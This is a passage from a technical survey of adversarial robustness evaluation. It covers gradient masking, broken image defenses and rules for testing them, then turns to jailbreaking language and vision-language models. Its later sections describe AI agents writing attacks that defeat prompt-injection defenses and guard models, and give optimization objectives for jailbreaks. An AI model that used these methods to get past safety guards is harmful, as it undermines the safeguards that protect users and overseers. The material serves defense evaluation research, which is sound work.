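PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model to rebuild each image in many steps before classifying it. Computing a gradient through these steps is like computing one through an extremely deep network. The gradient is a product of one factor per step, so over 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 grows it nearly 14,000-fold.

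Reparameterization avoids differentiating through the loop. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the defense leaves alone, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker then searches over $z$. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator $G$ that the defense itself uses, and the attack solves

$$\min_z\ \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier gets the image wrong and $c$ sets how much that counts against staying close to the original.

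Reparameterization worked for every image, with changes less than 1.5 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network, but only against a perfect version of Defense-GAN. In the 2018 study, the attacks on the real Defense-GAN and on PixelDefend used BPDA, so reparameterization alone did not break any real defense there.

### Masking that a network learns

Gradient masking can also occur without an identifiable component that causes it. Gomes tested a network trained on adversarial examples from the single-step attack FGSM, with a budget of 16/255. The network correctly classified 71% of ordinary images and 88.5% of images attacked by FGSM with the same budget, but PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. It had learned to make FGSM produce harmless images, which lowers the training loss just as real robustness would.

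Masking can also be partial. In Gomes's tests, Adversarial Interpolation, a published training method, scored 73.5% against PGD at 8/255 and 39% against AutoAttack. Much of its apparent robustness was masking, but 39% is far above the zero that an undefended network scores.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) report an even stranger case in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They put a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier, froze the classifier, and gave the denoiser at most one pass of adversarial training at a tiny learning rate. The denoiser contains no rounding, randomness or long loop, and it has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow. On CIFAR-10, the combined network classified 91% of ordinary images correctly and 88% after 50 steps of PGD with five restarts. BPDA, with the denoiser treated as the identity, reduced accuracy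 under attack to 0%. So a tester can't rule out masking just because every part of the design looks smooth.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five test results that suggest masking. In each, an attack does worse than it logically should.

1. **A single-step attack beats an iterative one.** With white-box access, an iterative attack should do at least as well as a single step. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
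2. **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** An attacker with white-box access can also run any black-box attack, so the extra knowledge can't hurt. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed this sign in its developers' own results. Accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack and 67% under a transfer attack.
3. **An attack without a budget doesn't always succeed.** With no limit, the attacker can replace the whole picture, and no classifier should survive that. The developers of Defense-GAN ran an unlimited attack that fooled their most vulnerable model 30% of the time and their strongest less than 5%.
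4. **Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** A blind search, even over 100,000 points or more, shouldn't beat a directed one.
5. **A larger budget doesn't help the attack.** Every image allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so success should rise with the budget, and a much larger budget should raise it a lot.

The one-pixel defense shows four of the five signs when PGD starts from the original pixel. An adversarial pixel made on the classifier without rounding also fools the defended version, while PGD run directly on the defended version fails. PGD fails at any perturbation budget, even with no limit. Random guessing succeeds after about sixteen tries on average, because values below 0.45 make up about a sixteenth of the allowed range. The first sign is missing because a single step and a thousand steps fail equally.

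### Why passing the five tests proves little

Athalye and colleagues wrote that the signs might not cover every case of masking, but many later papers used them as a checklist and took passing it as proof of real robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample.

Their example was Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns how strong the noise should be. It uses adversarial training as well. Its developers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on ImageNet photographs and attacked both, first with ordinary PGD and then, for the noisy networks, with gradients averaged by EOT. These are the accuracies for one typical version of the defense, which shares one noise strength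 across each layer:

| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD and EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to help by up to ten points. Under PGD with EOT, every one of the 16 noisy networks did worse than the same network without noise. Popovic and colleagues took the clean checklist result from the developers' report and didn't show that their own ImageNet networks would pass. But a clean result is plausible, because the five signs compare attacks with one another, and noise that weakens all the gradient attacks by a few points leaves their order unchanged. White-box attacks still beat black-box attacks, and many steps still beat one, even though the network looks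 more robust than it is.

They recommended adding expectation over transformation (EOT) to the checklist, but said that even this might not cover everything. The denoiser of Boytsov and colleagues supports this, since it has no randomness for EOT to average over.

They also found that picking a network at random for each query weakens the second sign of masking. Square, a black-box attack that changes patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, cut one denoiser-protected network on CIFAR-10 to 1% accuracy, which revealed the masking. But when the system picked one of three such networks at random for each query, Square left accuracy at 74%. This is probably because Square compares scores before and after a change, and the scores now differ for reasons unrelated to the change. With lightly adversarially trained classifiers behind the denoisers, a trio of this kind kept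 90.8% accuracy under an extended AutoAttack that included Square. Adversarial images made on the classifiers without their denoisers reduced that to 18.2%.

Papers still use these signs to argue that their results don't come from gradient masking. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) cites how accuracy changes with attack strength as evidence that its defense doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, cites as evidence against masking that transfer attacks failed where white-box attacks succeeded, though it leaves a full adaptive evaluation for later. Both may be right about their models, but Parametric Noise Injection also produced this kind of evidence.

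*DRIFT* (2025), another defense paper, compares the computed gradient with the slope measured by moving the image slightly in random directions and finds that they agree closely. This check catches gradients that are wrong at the image being tested, but it can't show that following the gradient leads to a successful attack. In the one-pixel example, moving the pixel by 0.01 either way leaves the score unchanged, so the measured slope and the gradient are both zero even though the defense is worthless. *DRIFT* also checks that its gradients aren't close to zero, which would catch the one-pixel defense but not a smooth network whose loss rises and then falls.

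*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a more telling check of defenses that compress an image and rebuild it. For one compression model, the attack was about as successful when random noise replaced the gradient. The gradient was therefore contributing almost nothing to the attack, and the measured robustness was mostly due to gradient masking.

### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

By 2024 all of this was well known, and a defense could still get past experienced people. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, described a classifier that works in three stages:

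1. It makes four versions of the image, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, and adds random noise, small shifts and small changes of color and contrast. The network receives all four together.
2. Many layers of the network, not only the last, make their own prediction. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the last layer hardly affects what earlier layers predict. A picture of a dog altered to look like a car still looks like a dog halfway through.
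3. A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions in a way that stops any one layer from dominating.

Without adversarial training, the best version scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation size of 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these scores to 78% and 51%, about four and nine points above the top leaderboard entries. The tests used AutoAttack's variant for randomized models. The CIFAR-10 scores came from only 128 images, so their margin of error was about seven points, larger than the claimed four-point lead.

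The appearance of the attacks impressed people more than the scores did. An attack on an ordinary classifier looks like static. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan followed their model's gradient from a photo of a pear toward "apple", an edge appeared that divided the pear into two apples. When they started from plain gray, following the gradient produced recognizable objects. They proposed that a model whose adversarial attacks usually make sense to people will also be robust. This seemed reasonable because a masked gradient should be useless, and a gradient that can produce an apple clearly carries information about apples.

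But the pear attack could change each pixel value by up to 128/255, sixteen times the budget in the robustness tests. A gradient can be useful for finding large changes but not the small one that fools the network. The interpretable gradients may also have come from the noise, shifts and several resolutions built into the defense, a simpler explanation than robustness. In the same paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked ordinary CLIP models, which had no defense, and got static. When they added noise and random shifts to the search and built the change from several resolutions, they got recognizable pictures of buildings and boats.

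CrossMax makes trouble for a gradient attack in a way that one can work out from its definition. Let $z_{n,c}$ be the score that layer $n$ gives to class $c$. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest score:

$$a_{n,c} = z_{n,c} - \max_{c'} z_{n,c'}$$

Next, for each class, it subtracts the highest of these values across the layers, and takes the third-highest result as the final score. Writing $a_{(i),c}$ for the $i$-th highest value for class $c$, the final score is

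$$Y_c = a_{(3),c} - a_{(1),c}.$$

The gradient for one class therefore runs through only two layers at any moment, even if the network has 54, and it switches to a different pair as soon as two layers swap ranks. Because the final score is the third-highest value minus the highest, lowering the highest value raises the score. If the three highest values for "road" are −1, −2 and −4, the final score is −3, and lowering the top value from −1 to −2 raises it to −2. An attacker who follows the gradient toward "road" is partly lowering the value for "road" in the layer where it is highest.

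Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted the important layer to keep changing, and described the result as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker". That is close to a description of gradient masking. In one of their experiments, CrossMax only changed how the outputs of ten individually fragile networks were combined, yet it raised their combined robust accuracy from 4% to 22% at a budget of 4/255.

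They did consider masking. In one test they replaced the third stage's ranking step with a plain average, and a CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argued that accidental masking would have caused a larger drop. However, the averaged version still had the random noise, which is another source of masking, and the adversarial training, which provides some real robustness.

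*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić et al., 2024) found severe gradient masking from both the randomness and CrossMax. One version of the defense had a robust accuracy of 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Standard adaptive techniques, added one after another, reduced this to 10.9% at the same perturbation budget of 8/255. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10.

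### The bug in the first break

The 10.9% comes from a corrected version. The first version, posted in November 2024, reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains how the attack used to get that figure did not stay within its stated constraints.

The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code correctly clipped the image to within 8/255 of its starting point. But each new round treated the previous round's output as the original, so the limit moved with the image. When Fort reran the code, the largest change was 8/255 after one round, 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255, enough to turn any picture gray.

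Fort found the error by writing his own version of the attack, getting different results, and then reading the attackers' code. The attackers acknowledged the mistake within days, in December 2024. Measuring the distance between each finished image and its original would have revealed it.

The correction restored some of the defense's accuracy but didn't support its original claims. Fort says that a stronger version, using all 54 layers of a larger network, keeps more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 against attacks that respect the budget. The 2024 paper had reported 46% to 48% for its CIFAR-100 ensembles without adversarial training. Fort calls the new result preliminary, and it comes from his own attack, so a better attack could lower it.

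He also argues that some of the remaining successful attacks shouldn't count, because they change what people see. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two altered images, a house that the model now called a road and a sea that it called a mountain. Most people agreed with the model when choosing from a short list of classes. This fits the earlier suggestion that a change of 8/255 can make such tiny pictures unclear. But we can't tell from two chosen images and a short list of answers how often this happens. It would have to happen for about half of all test images to explain the fall from 61.8% to 10.9%.

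## What rules for testing defenses came out of the failures?

By 2019, researchers had broken enough defenses to see the same testing mistakes recur. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) published a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Each item would have exposed several faulty evaluations they knew of. A year later, when Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, they also described how they had found each attack, and none required new techniques. The defenses' developers had often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense, without considering how their own defense differed.

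Robustness is harder to test than ordinary accuracy, which can be measured by running the model on some images and counting the correct answers. A robustness claim means that no allowed change to an image will defeat the defense, and failing to find one that does is only weak evidence for the claim. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask developers to try as hard as they can to break their own defense once it is finished.

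### State what the attacker may do

A threat model sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, nobody can refute a defense, because its developers can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope.

The attacker in a test should know how the defense works, a rule cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. A defense may still keep a small secret if its owner can easily replace it and attackers can't extract it by sending queries. Fresh random noise for every image qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output doesn't, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

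In their 2017 study of ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner included an attacker who didn't know about the detector, to show that some detectors failed even then. They later regretted not making that purpose clear, and asked others not to cite the study as a reason to consider such a weak attacker.

Attacks must also stay within the threat model. Images that exceed the stated budget don't count as breaking the defense, which is why the bug in the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" mattered.

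### Attack the whole system, with a loss that matches the goal

Some developers test only the part of their system that is easy to attack. One defense compressed every image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its developers couldn't compute gradients through the compression, so they attacked the network alone and tried the resulting images on the full system. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) repeated this kind of test on a network with an extra layer that lacked useful gradients, and measured 74% robust accuracy. Accuracy fell to 1% when the paper's attack targeted the full system, using BPDA to approximate gradients for the parts without useful ones.

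*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) still found the same gap when it tested defenses for AI agents that look at web-shop pages. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defense and 8.3% against one who accounted for it. The figures for added random noise were 39.6% and 12.1%.

A loss can also measure the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values mean a stronger attack, and they found problems with consistency in five of their thirteen cases. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes a newer example, a defense that gives the classifier extra "dummy" classes. Standard attacks push the image toward the easiest incorrect class to reach, and the defense ensures that this is a dummy. Reaching a dummy class doesn't defeat the defense, so the measured robustness is too high.

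Tramèr and colleagues also advise keeping attacks simple. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defenses, often because only one or two parts of a complicated defense mattered. Simple attacks are also easier to debug.

### Push until the result stops changing

An attack has converged when more effort no longer helps. The checklist's test is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, white-box attacks usually need under 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries. Any realistic attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000, so a defense can't count on the attacker stopping early. The evaluation of ensemble diversity, which used an attack with only ten small steps, would have failed this check.

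Besides running an attack for more steps, evaluators can vary the weight it gives to each of its aims. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) presents a defense for CLIP that includes a detector, and tests it with an attack designed both to cause a wrong label and to evade the detector, with a weight $\beta$ on evasion. Robust accuracy was 39.6% with $\beta = 0$, 27.2% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 34.7% with $\beta = 1$. Only the lowest figure is useful as an estimate of robustness, and a finer search over $\beta$ might lower it further. Testing only $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 7.5 points.

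Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget, increasing the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If the curve flattens before that, the attack is broken, for the same reasons that explain the warning signs of gradient masking. Plotting the full curve also prevents developers from reporting only the budget at which their defense looks best.

### Release the code

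Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release a defense's code, the exact trained model used in the paper, and a one-line command that runs the whole defense on an image. Athalye and colleagues had to rebuild some of the defenses from the 2018 conference before attacking them, and the rebuilding took five times as long as the attacks. Rebuilding also introduces errors, such as the one that led to the erratum on stochastic activation pruning.

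Releasing code helps less than one would hope, because it stops working over time. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, found 211 suitably varied image-defense papers with public code, but could run the defenses from only 46 of them. Most failures came from outdated libraries and missing instructions.

The checklist's authors warn against following it mechanically. A useless defense could pass every item, while adversarial training, which held, doesn't tick every box.

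### Score each input by its worst result

Suppose a tester runs several attacks. A common way to report the results is one accuracy per attack, or an average. But a real attacker needs only one attack to work on the image at hand, and can try them all. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each image first and averaging afterward:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\ \min_{a \in A}\ c(a(x))$$

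Here $X$ is the set of test images, $A$ is the set of attacks, and $c(a(x))$ is 1 if the model still classifies image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For jailbreaks, where 1 means that the attack succeeded, the minimum becomes a maximum. The result is the best-of-suite ASR, the share of harmful requests broken by at least one attack in the set:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\ \max_{a \in A}\ I_a(Q_i)$$

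The average attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show whether different attacks break the same requests. For example, if three attacks are each tried on ten requests, attack A might break requests 1 and 2, attack B 3 and 4, and attack C 5 and 6. Each attack has an ASR of 20%, so the average and the best single-attack score are also 20%. But an attacker who tries all three breaks six of the ten requests, for a best-of-suite ASR of 60%. If all three attacks had broken only requests 1 and 2, the average and the best-of-suite ASR would both be 20%.

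On image classifiers, the score under the best single attack is often close to the worst-case score, because strong attacks tend to succeed on the same images. The less their successes overlap, the larger the gap between the two scores can be.

A best-of-suite score can only rise as the tester adds attacks, so it means little without a list of the attacks. Judge errors can also inflate it. If a judge wrongly calls 5% of harmless answers harmful, independently each time, three useless attacks will produce a best-of-suite ASR of about 14%. With a randomized defense, an attack can also succeed once by chance. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* deals with this by scoring the finished images on fresh random draws.

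### AutoAttack, a standard minimum

Most developers don't tune their attacks well. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a package that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and scores each image by the worst result:

- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far.
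- Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that flips the label.
- Square, the black-box attack that changes patches at random, with 5,000 queries.

The new loss, called the difference of logits ratio, fixes the problem that had made defensive distillation look strong. With $z_y$ the score of the correct class and $z_{\pi_1} \ge z_{\pi_2} \ge z_{\pi_3}$ the three highest scores, its basic form is

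$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

If the correct class scores 10 and the next two classes score 8 and 4, the loss is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes the cross-entropy gradient round to zero, but this loss stays at about −0.33 and its gradient still gives a useful direction.

AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy by more than ten points for 13 of 49 networks without randomness. Its variety of attacks mattered because a network could withstand one attack and fail against another. On one network, Auto-PGD left 89.5% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with the new loss. On another, the four attacks left 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2%. These average 47.0%, but the network classified only 29.4% of images correctly under all four attacks.

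Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense", but it has clear limits. Against randomized defenses, they had to average 20 gradients per step, make Square average over 20 runs, and drop FAB, whose images lie so close to the boundary between two labels that a little noise stops them from working. Even this variant greatly overestimated the robustness of "Ensemble everything everywhere".

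Defenses with unusual parts are also a problem for AutoAttack. Pintor and colleagues ran only its two Auto-PGD attacks on several defenses already known to be weak. Neither attack can be run directly on the JPEG defense, and images made on the undefended network left it with 51% and 70% accuracy, compared with 1% under the adapted attack. On k-winners-take-all, the two attacks left 35% and 28% accuracy, compared with 9% under the adapted attack. The full AutoAttack package would have done somewhat better, since it includes Square, which needs no gradients. But it still left 18.5% accuracy on a version of k-winners-take-all that Croce and Hein tested, while Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced accuracy on a similar version to almost zero.

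### Test the attack before trusting it

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a way to check for a weak attack, which is to plant an adversarial example and see whether the attack finds it. The test works like this:

1. Take a test image and make many slightly altered copies. Most lie well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one lies right at its limit.
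2. Run all the copies through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to give the inner copies one label and the copies at the limit another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. The new network now has at least one adversarial example within the budget, by construction. Run the original attack on it.
5. Repeat for many images. The score is the share on which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass.

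The tester also runs a random search with about the same number of tries as the attack. If the random search succeeds nearly as often, the test was too easy to be informative.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to thirteen published defenses, some of which were also among Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen. The original attacks failed the test for eleven defenses, including two that nobody had yet broken. One of those two was a training method by Anindya Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack scored 0.04. Zimmermann and colleagues traced the low score to a setting in the code that let the network's internal statistics shift during the attack. After they fixed the setting and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

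The other was a detector whose developers had attacked only the classifier next to it. For detectors, Zimmermann and colleagues add a second, inverted test, in which the attack has to find an image that does set off the detector. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both tests. The developers' attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on them, and a better attack took the defense from 99% to below 12%.

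Two faulty evaluations still passed the planted test. In one, the attack worked, but the developers had set it to move images away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test can't catch this error because its network classifies every image correctly before the attack. In the other evaluation, the test was too easy, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. The test also needs adapting for networks without an ordinary last layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues expect developers of unusual defenses to design their own version.

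Failing the test shows that a defense's evaluation is uninformative, not that the defense is weak. Some attacks that broke these defenses also failed the test, which suggests that even stronger attacks exist.

Pintor and colleagues watch the attack as it runs instead. They define six indicators, each with a usual fix:

| Indicator | What sets it off | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it gives an error | BPDA |
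| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image move the loss by 10% or more on average | Average gradients (EOT) |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial image but returned a later one that isn't | Keep the best image |
| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving by 1% or more over the last ten steps | More steps or another step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in model but not the real defense | Attack the full defense |
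| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no budget | Change the loss |

A newly discovered problem, called silent success, was that the PGD code in the four most popular attack libraries returned the last image it reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. In the original test of the k-winners-take-all defense, this hid successful attacks on 23% of the images.

The first four fixes are fairly mechanical. The last two require someone to understand the defense, and Pintor and colleagues say they aren't easy to automate. They also say that even if none of the six indicators is triggered, an attack nobody has tried could still break the defense, just as software that passes its tests can still have bugs.

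### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "*cannot* be automated". Running an attack was already automated, but a person still had to work out which loss to use and how to get a gradient through the defense's unusual parts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that simple algorithms such as PGD break image defenses far more effectively than any human could by hand, whereas in ordinary computer security most new attacks come from human ingenuity. Early attempts to automate the remaining human work, such as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), searched for good combinations of existing attacks, which doesn't help if none of them suits the defense.

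*AutoAdvExBench* tests the 2020 claim directly, and its team includes Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini, two of the people behind that claim. An AI agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images and has to produce adversarial versions within the usual limit on changes to each image. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from real research code and 24 tidy ones from an online course. A defense counts as broken if the agent cuts its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

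In the March 2025 preprint, the best agent broke 11 of the 51 real defenses, or about 21%. Working in four stages, it got 31 defenses to run in the required form, found usable gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and made a multi-step attack work on 11. When a defense had obfuscated gradients that pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the fix, which required the kind of insight that Tramèr and colleagues had in mind. Old software also caused trouble, and the agent broke none of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library.

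In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defenses, while several agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the tidy ones. Some of the real defenses may be impossible to break by this standard. For example, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network has 87.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 44.0% under AutoAttack, just over half its unaltered accuracy. Some also have published breaks that the models may have seen in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper hardly helped in the preprint's tests.

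Agents have also attacked language model defenses, using text instead of images. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, coding assistants read the code of three published defenses against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). The assistants worked out how the defenses operated and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

*Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of 33 existing attack algorithms and had them write, test and improve new ones in a loop. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open guard model from OpenAI, the best existing algorithm succeeded on 48% of 40 harmful requests not used in development. The best algorithm written by an agent (Claude Opus 4.6) succeeded on 80%. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the figures were 82% and 100%.

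These agents mostly recombined and tuned known methods, and did much worse without the library. *Claudini* also compares them with existing algorithms, not human experts. The algorithm that scored 100% came from work on three unrelated models, so it was a better general attack rather than one adapted to that defense. Still, recombining and tuning known methods also fairly describes how Tramèr and colleagues broke their thirteen defenses.

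So the 2020 claim no longer holds as written. Agents can adapt attacks to a good share of published defenses, and newer models are probably better at it than those in these tests. *Claudini* argues that this kind of automated search should become the minimum for evaluating a defense, which seems reasonable because the preprint's agents spent only about $0.50 to $4 per defense. But an agent's failure to break a defense is still weak evidence that the defense works, because the agents in *AutoAdvExBench* failed on most of the real defenses, including some that people had already broken.

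### A checklist

1. The developers state what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and assume that the attacker knows the defense.
2. The attack targets the whole system, including any preprocessing, detector or guard.
3. The attack's loss rises only when the attack gets closer to what the test counts as success.
4. Doubling the steps or changing the attack's settings doesn't make it more successful.
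5. The attack works when it should: on the undefended model, with a very large budget, and on a planted example.
6. The tester uses several different kinds of attack, scores each input by its worst result, and checks the finished inputs against the budget and on fresh random draws.
7. The results include the cost to ordinary use, such as lost accuracy or over-refusal.
8. The code and model are public, and someone other than the developers has tried to break the defense.

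## Do those rules still apply when the goal is a jailbreak?

Most of them do, but some need rewriting, because the image problem was unusually easy to state. The attacker on a classifier looks for the change within a budget that raises the loss most, and a computer can check every part of that. Someone trying to jailbreak a VLM solves something closer to

$$\max_{x^i,\,x^t}\ \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x^i,\, x^t)}\big[H(Y)\big].$$

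Here $x^i$ can be any image and $x^t$ any text, $Y$ is an answer the model might give, and $H(Y)$ is a judge's score for how harmful that answer is. The formula adapts one for text models from *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025). It has no budget and no correct label, and nobody has a formal definition of $H$.

### No limit and no label

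Image researchers had to limit how much an attacker could change a picture because the right answer depends on the picture. If someone replaces a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer, so the swap isn't an attack. Instructions for building a bomb are harmful whatever input produced them, so jailbreak researchers nearly always let the attacker enter any input.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, that jailbreak results are hard to compare. Two teams that both use an image perturbation budget of 8/255 have worked on the same problem, but there is no common scale for a role-play prompt and a string of gibberish. It's also unclear what should count as a jailbreak. If a user types "please repeat" followed by some harmful text, the model may well repeat it, but we learn nothing about the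 model from that.

There is some precedent for attacks without a perturbation budget. The 2019 checklist from Carlini and colleagues mentions malware detectors, where the attacker can change a program in any way that keeps it harmful. A tester can check that the program still works by running it, but whether a paragraph about chemistry would help someone build a weapon is a matter of judgment, and people without the relevant expertise struggle to make it.

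Rando and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks are harder than adversarial images to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work could produce little progress. They want papers to state their purpose. If a paper aims to demonstrate a danger in a real product, a loose definition of harm is enough. If it aims at scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems, such as attacks limited by a pixel budget.

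They also discuss several objections:

- Jailbreaks might be the easier problem. A classifier has to keep recognizing guacamole while never calling a cat guacamole, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it's hard to say which outputs to forbid.
- The field may have picked the right problem at last. Everyone knew that the pixel budget was a simplification, and real security is messier. They accept that this might explain the added difficulty, but messy problems still make progress hard to measure.
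- Newer models are harder to jailbreak. They grant that this may be generally true, but say that it mostly concerns typical attacks and not the worst case.

Random testing can miss failures that an attacker could find. The 2019 checklist gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

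Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) mostly agree in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, the closest thing to a published reply. They also blame the lost decade on improvised defenses that researchers published without rigorous, standardized tests. Their remedy is to simplify what researchers try to achieve.

For VLMs, an obvious narrow problem of this sort is whether any altered version of a given photo, within a set limit on pixel changes, can make the model write a specific sentence it should never write. Passing this test would be only a small part of safety, because the model could still comply with a harmful request typed into the picture. However, other researchers could check a claim that a model passes and refute it if it were false.

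### A loss that stands in for harm

An attacker who wants to use gradients needs a loss, and "harmful" doesn't have a derivative. The usual substitute is the probability that the answer starts with a particular agreeable or harmful opening, $y_{\text{open}}$:

$$\max_{x}\ P_\theta(y_{\text{open}} \mid x)$$

This takes little compute, because the attacker can calculate it in one pass without generating a whole answer. It also worked well on early chatbots. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) used it in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* and found that a model that began with something harmful would continue that way.

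Later models don't always carry on. Geisler and colleagues show an attack on Gemma 1.1 7B, a small Google model, that raised the chance of the chosen opening above 60%. The model then finished the answer harmlessly. Splitting the probability of a harmful answer into two parts makes the problem clear:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{open})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{open}) + P(\text{other})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{other})$$

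The loss measures only $P(\text{open})$. Suppose that other openings never lead to harm. One attack input produces the opening 90% of the time, and the model follows it with real help in 5% of those cases, so the attack succeeds 4.5% of the time. Another produces the opening only 30% of the time, but the model then helps in 80% of cases, so the attack succeeds 24% of the time. The loss ranks the first input far above the second. Tramèr and colleagues found this inconsistency in five of the thirteen image defenses they studied, but here it is part of the standard attack.

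Geisler and colleagues replaced the loss with the expected score from a judge. At each step, their attack collects up to four answers, including the model's most likely answer, a random one and the best harmful one so far. A judge model scores them. The attack then changes the prompt to make the answers that scored above the average of the others more likely, and the rest less likely. In symbols, with $K$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_K$, it follows

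$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[H(y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} H(y_j)\Big]\,\nabla_x \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

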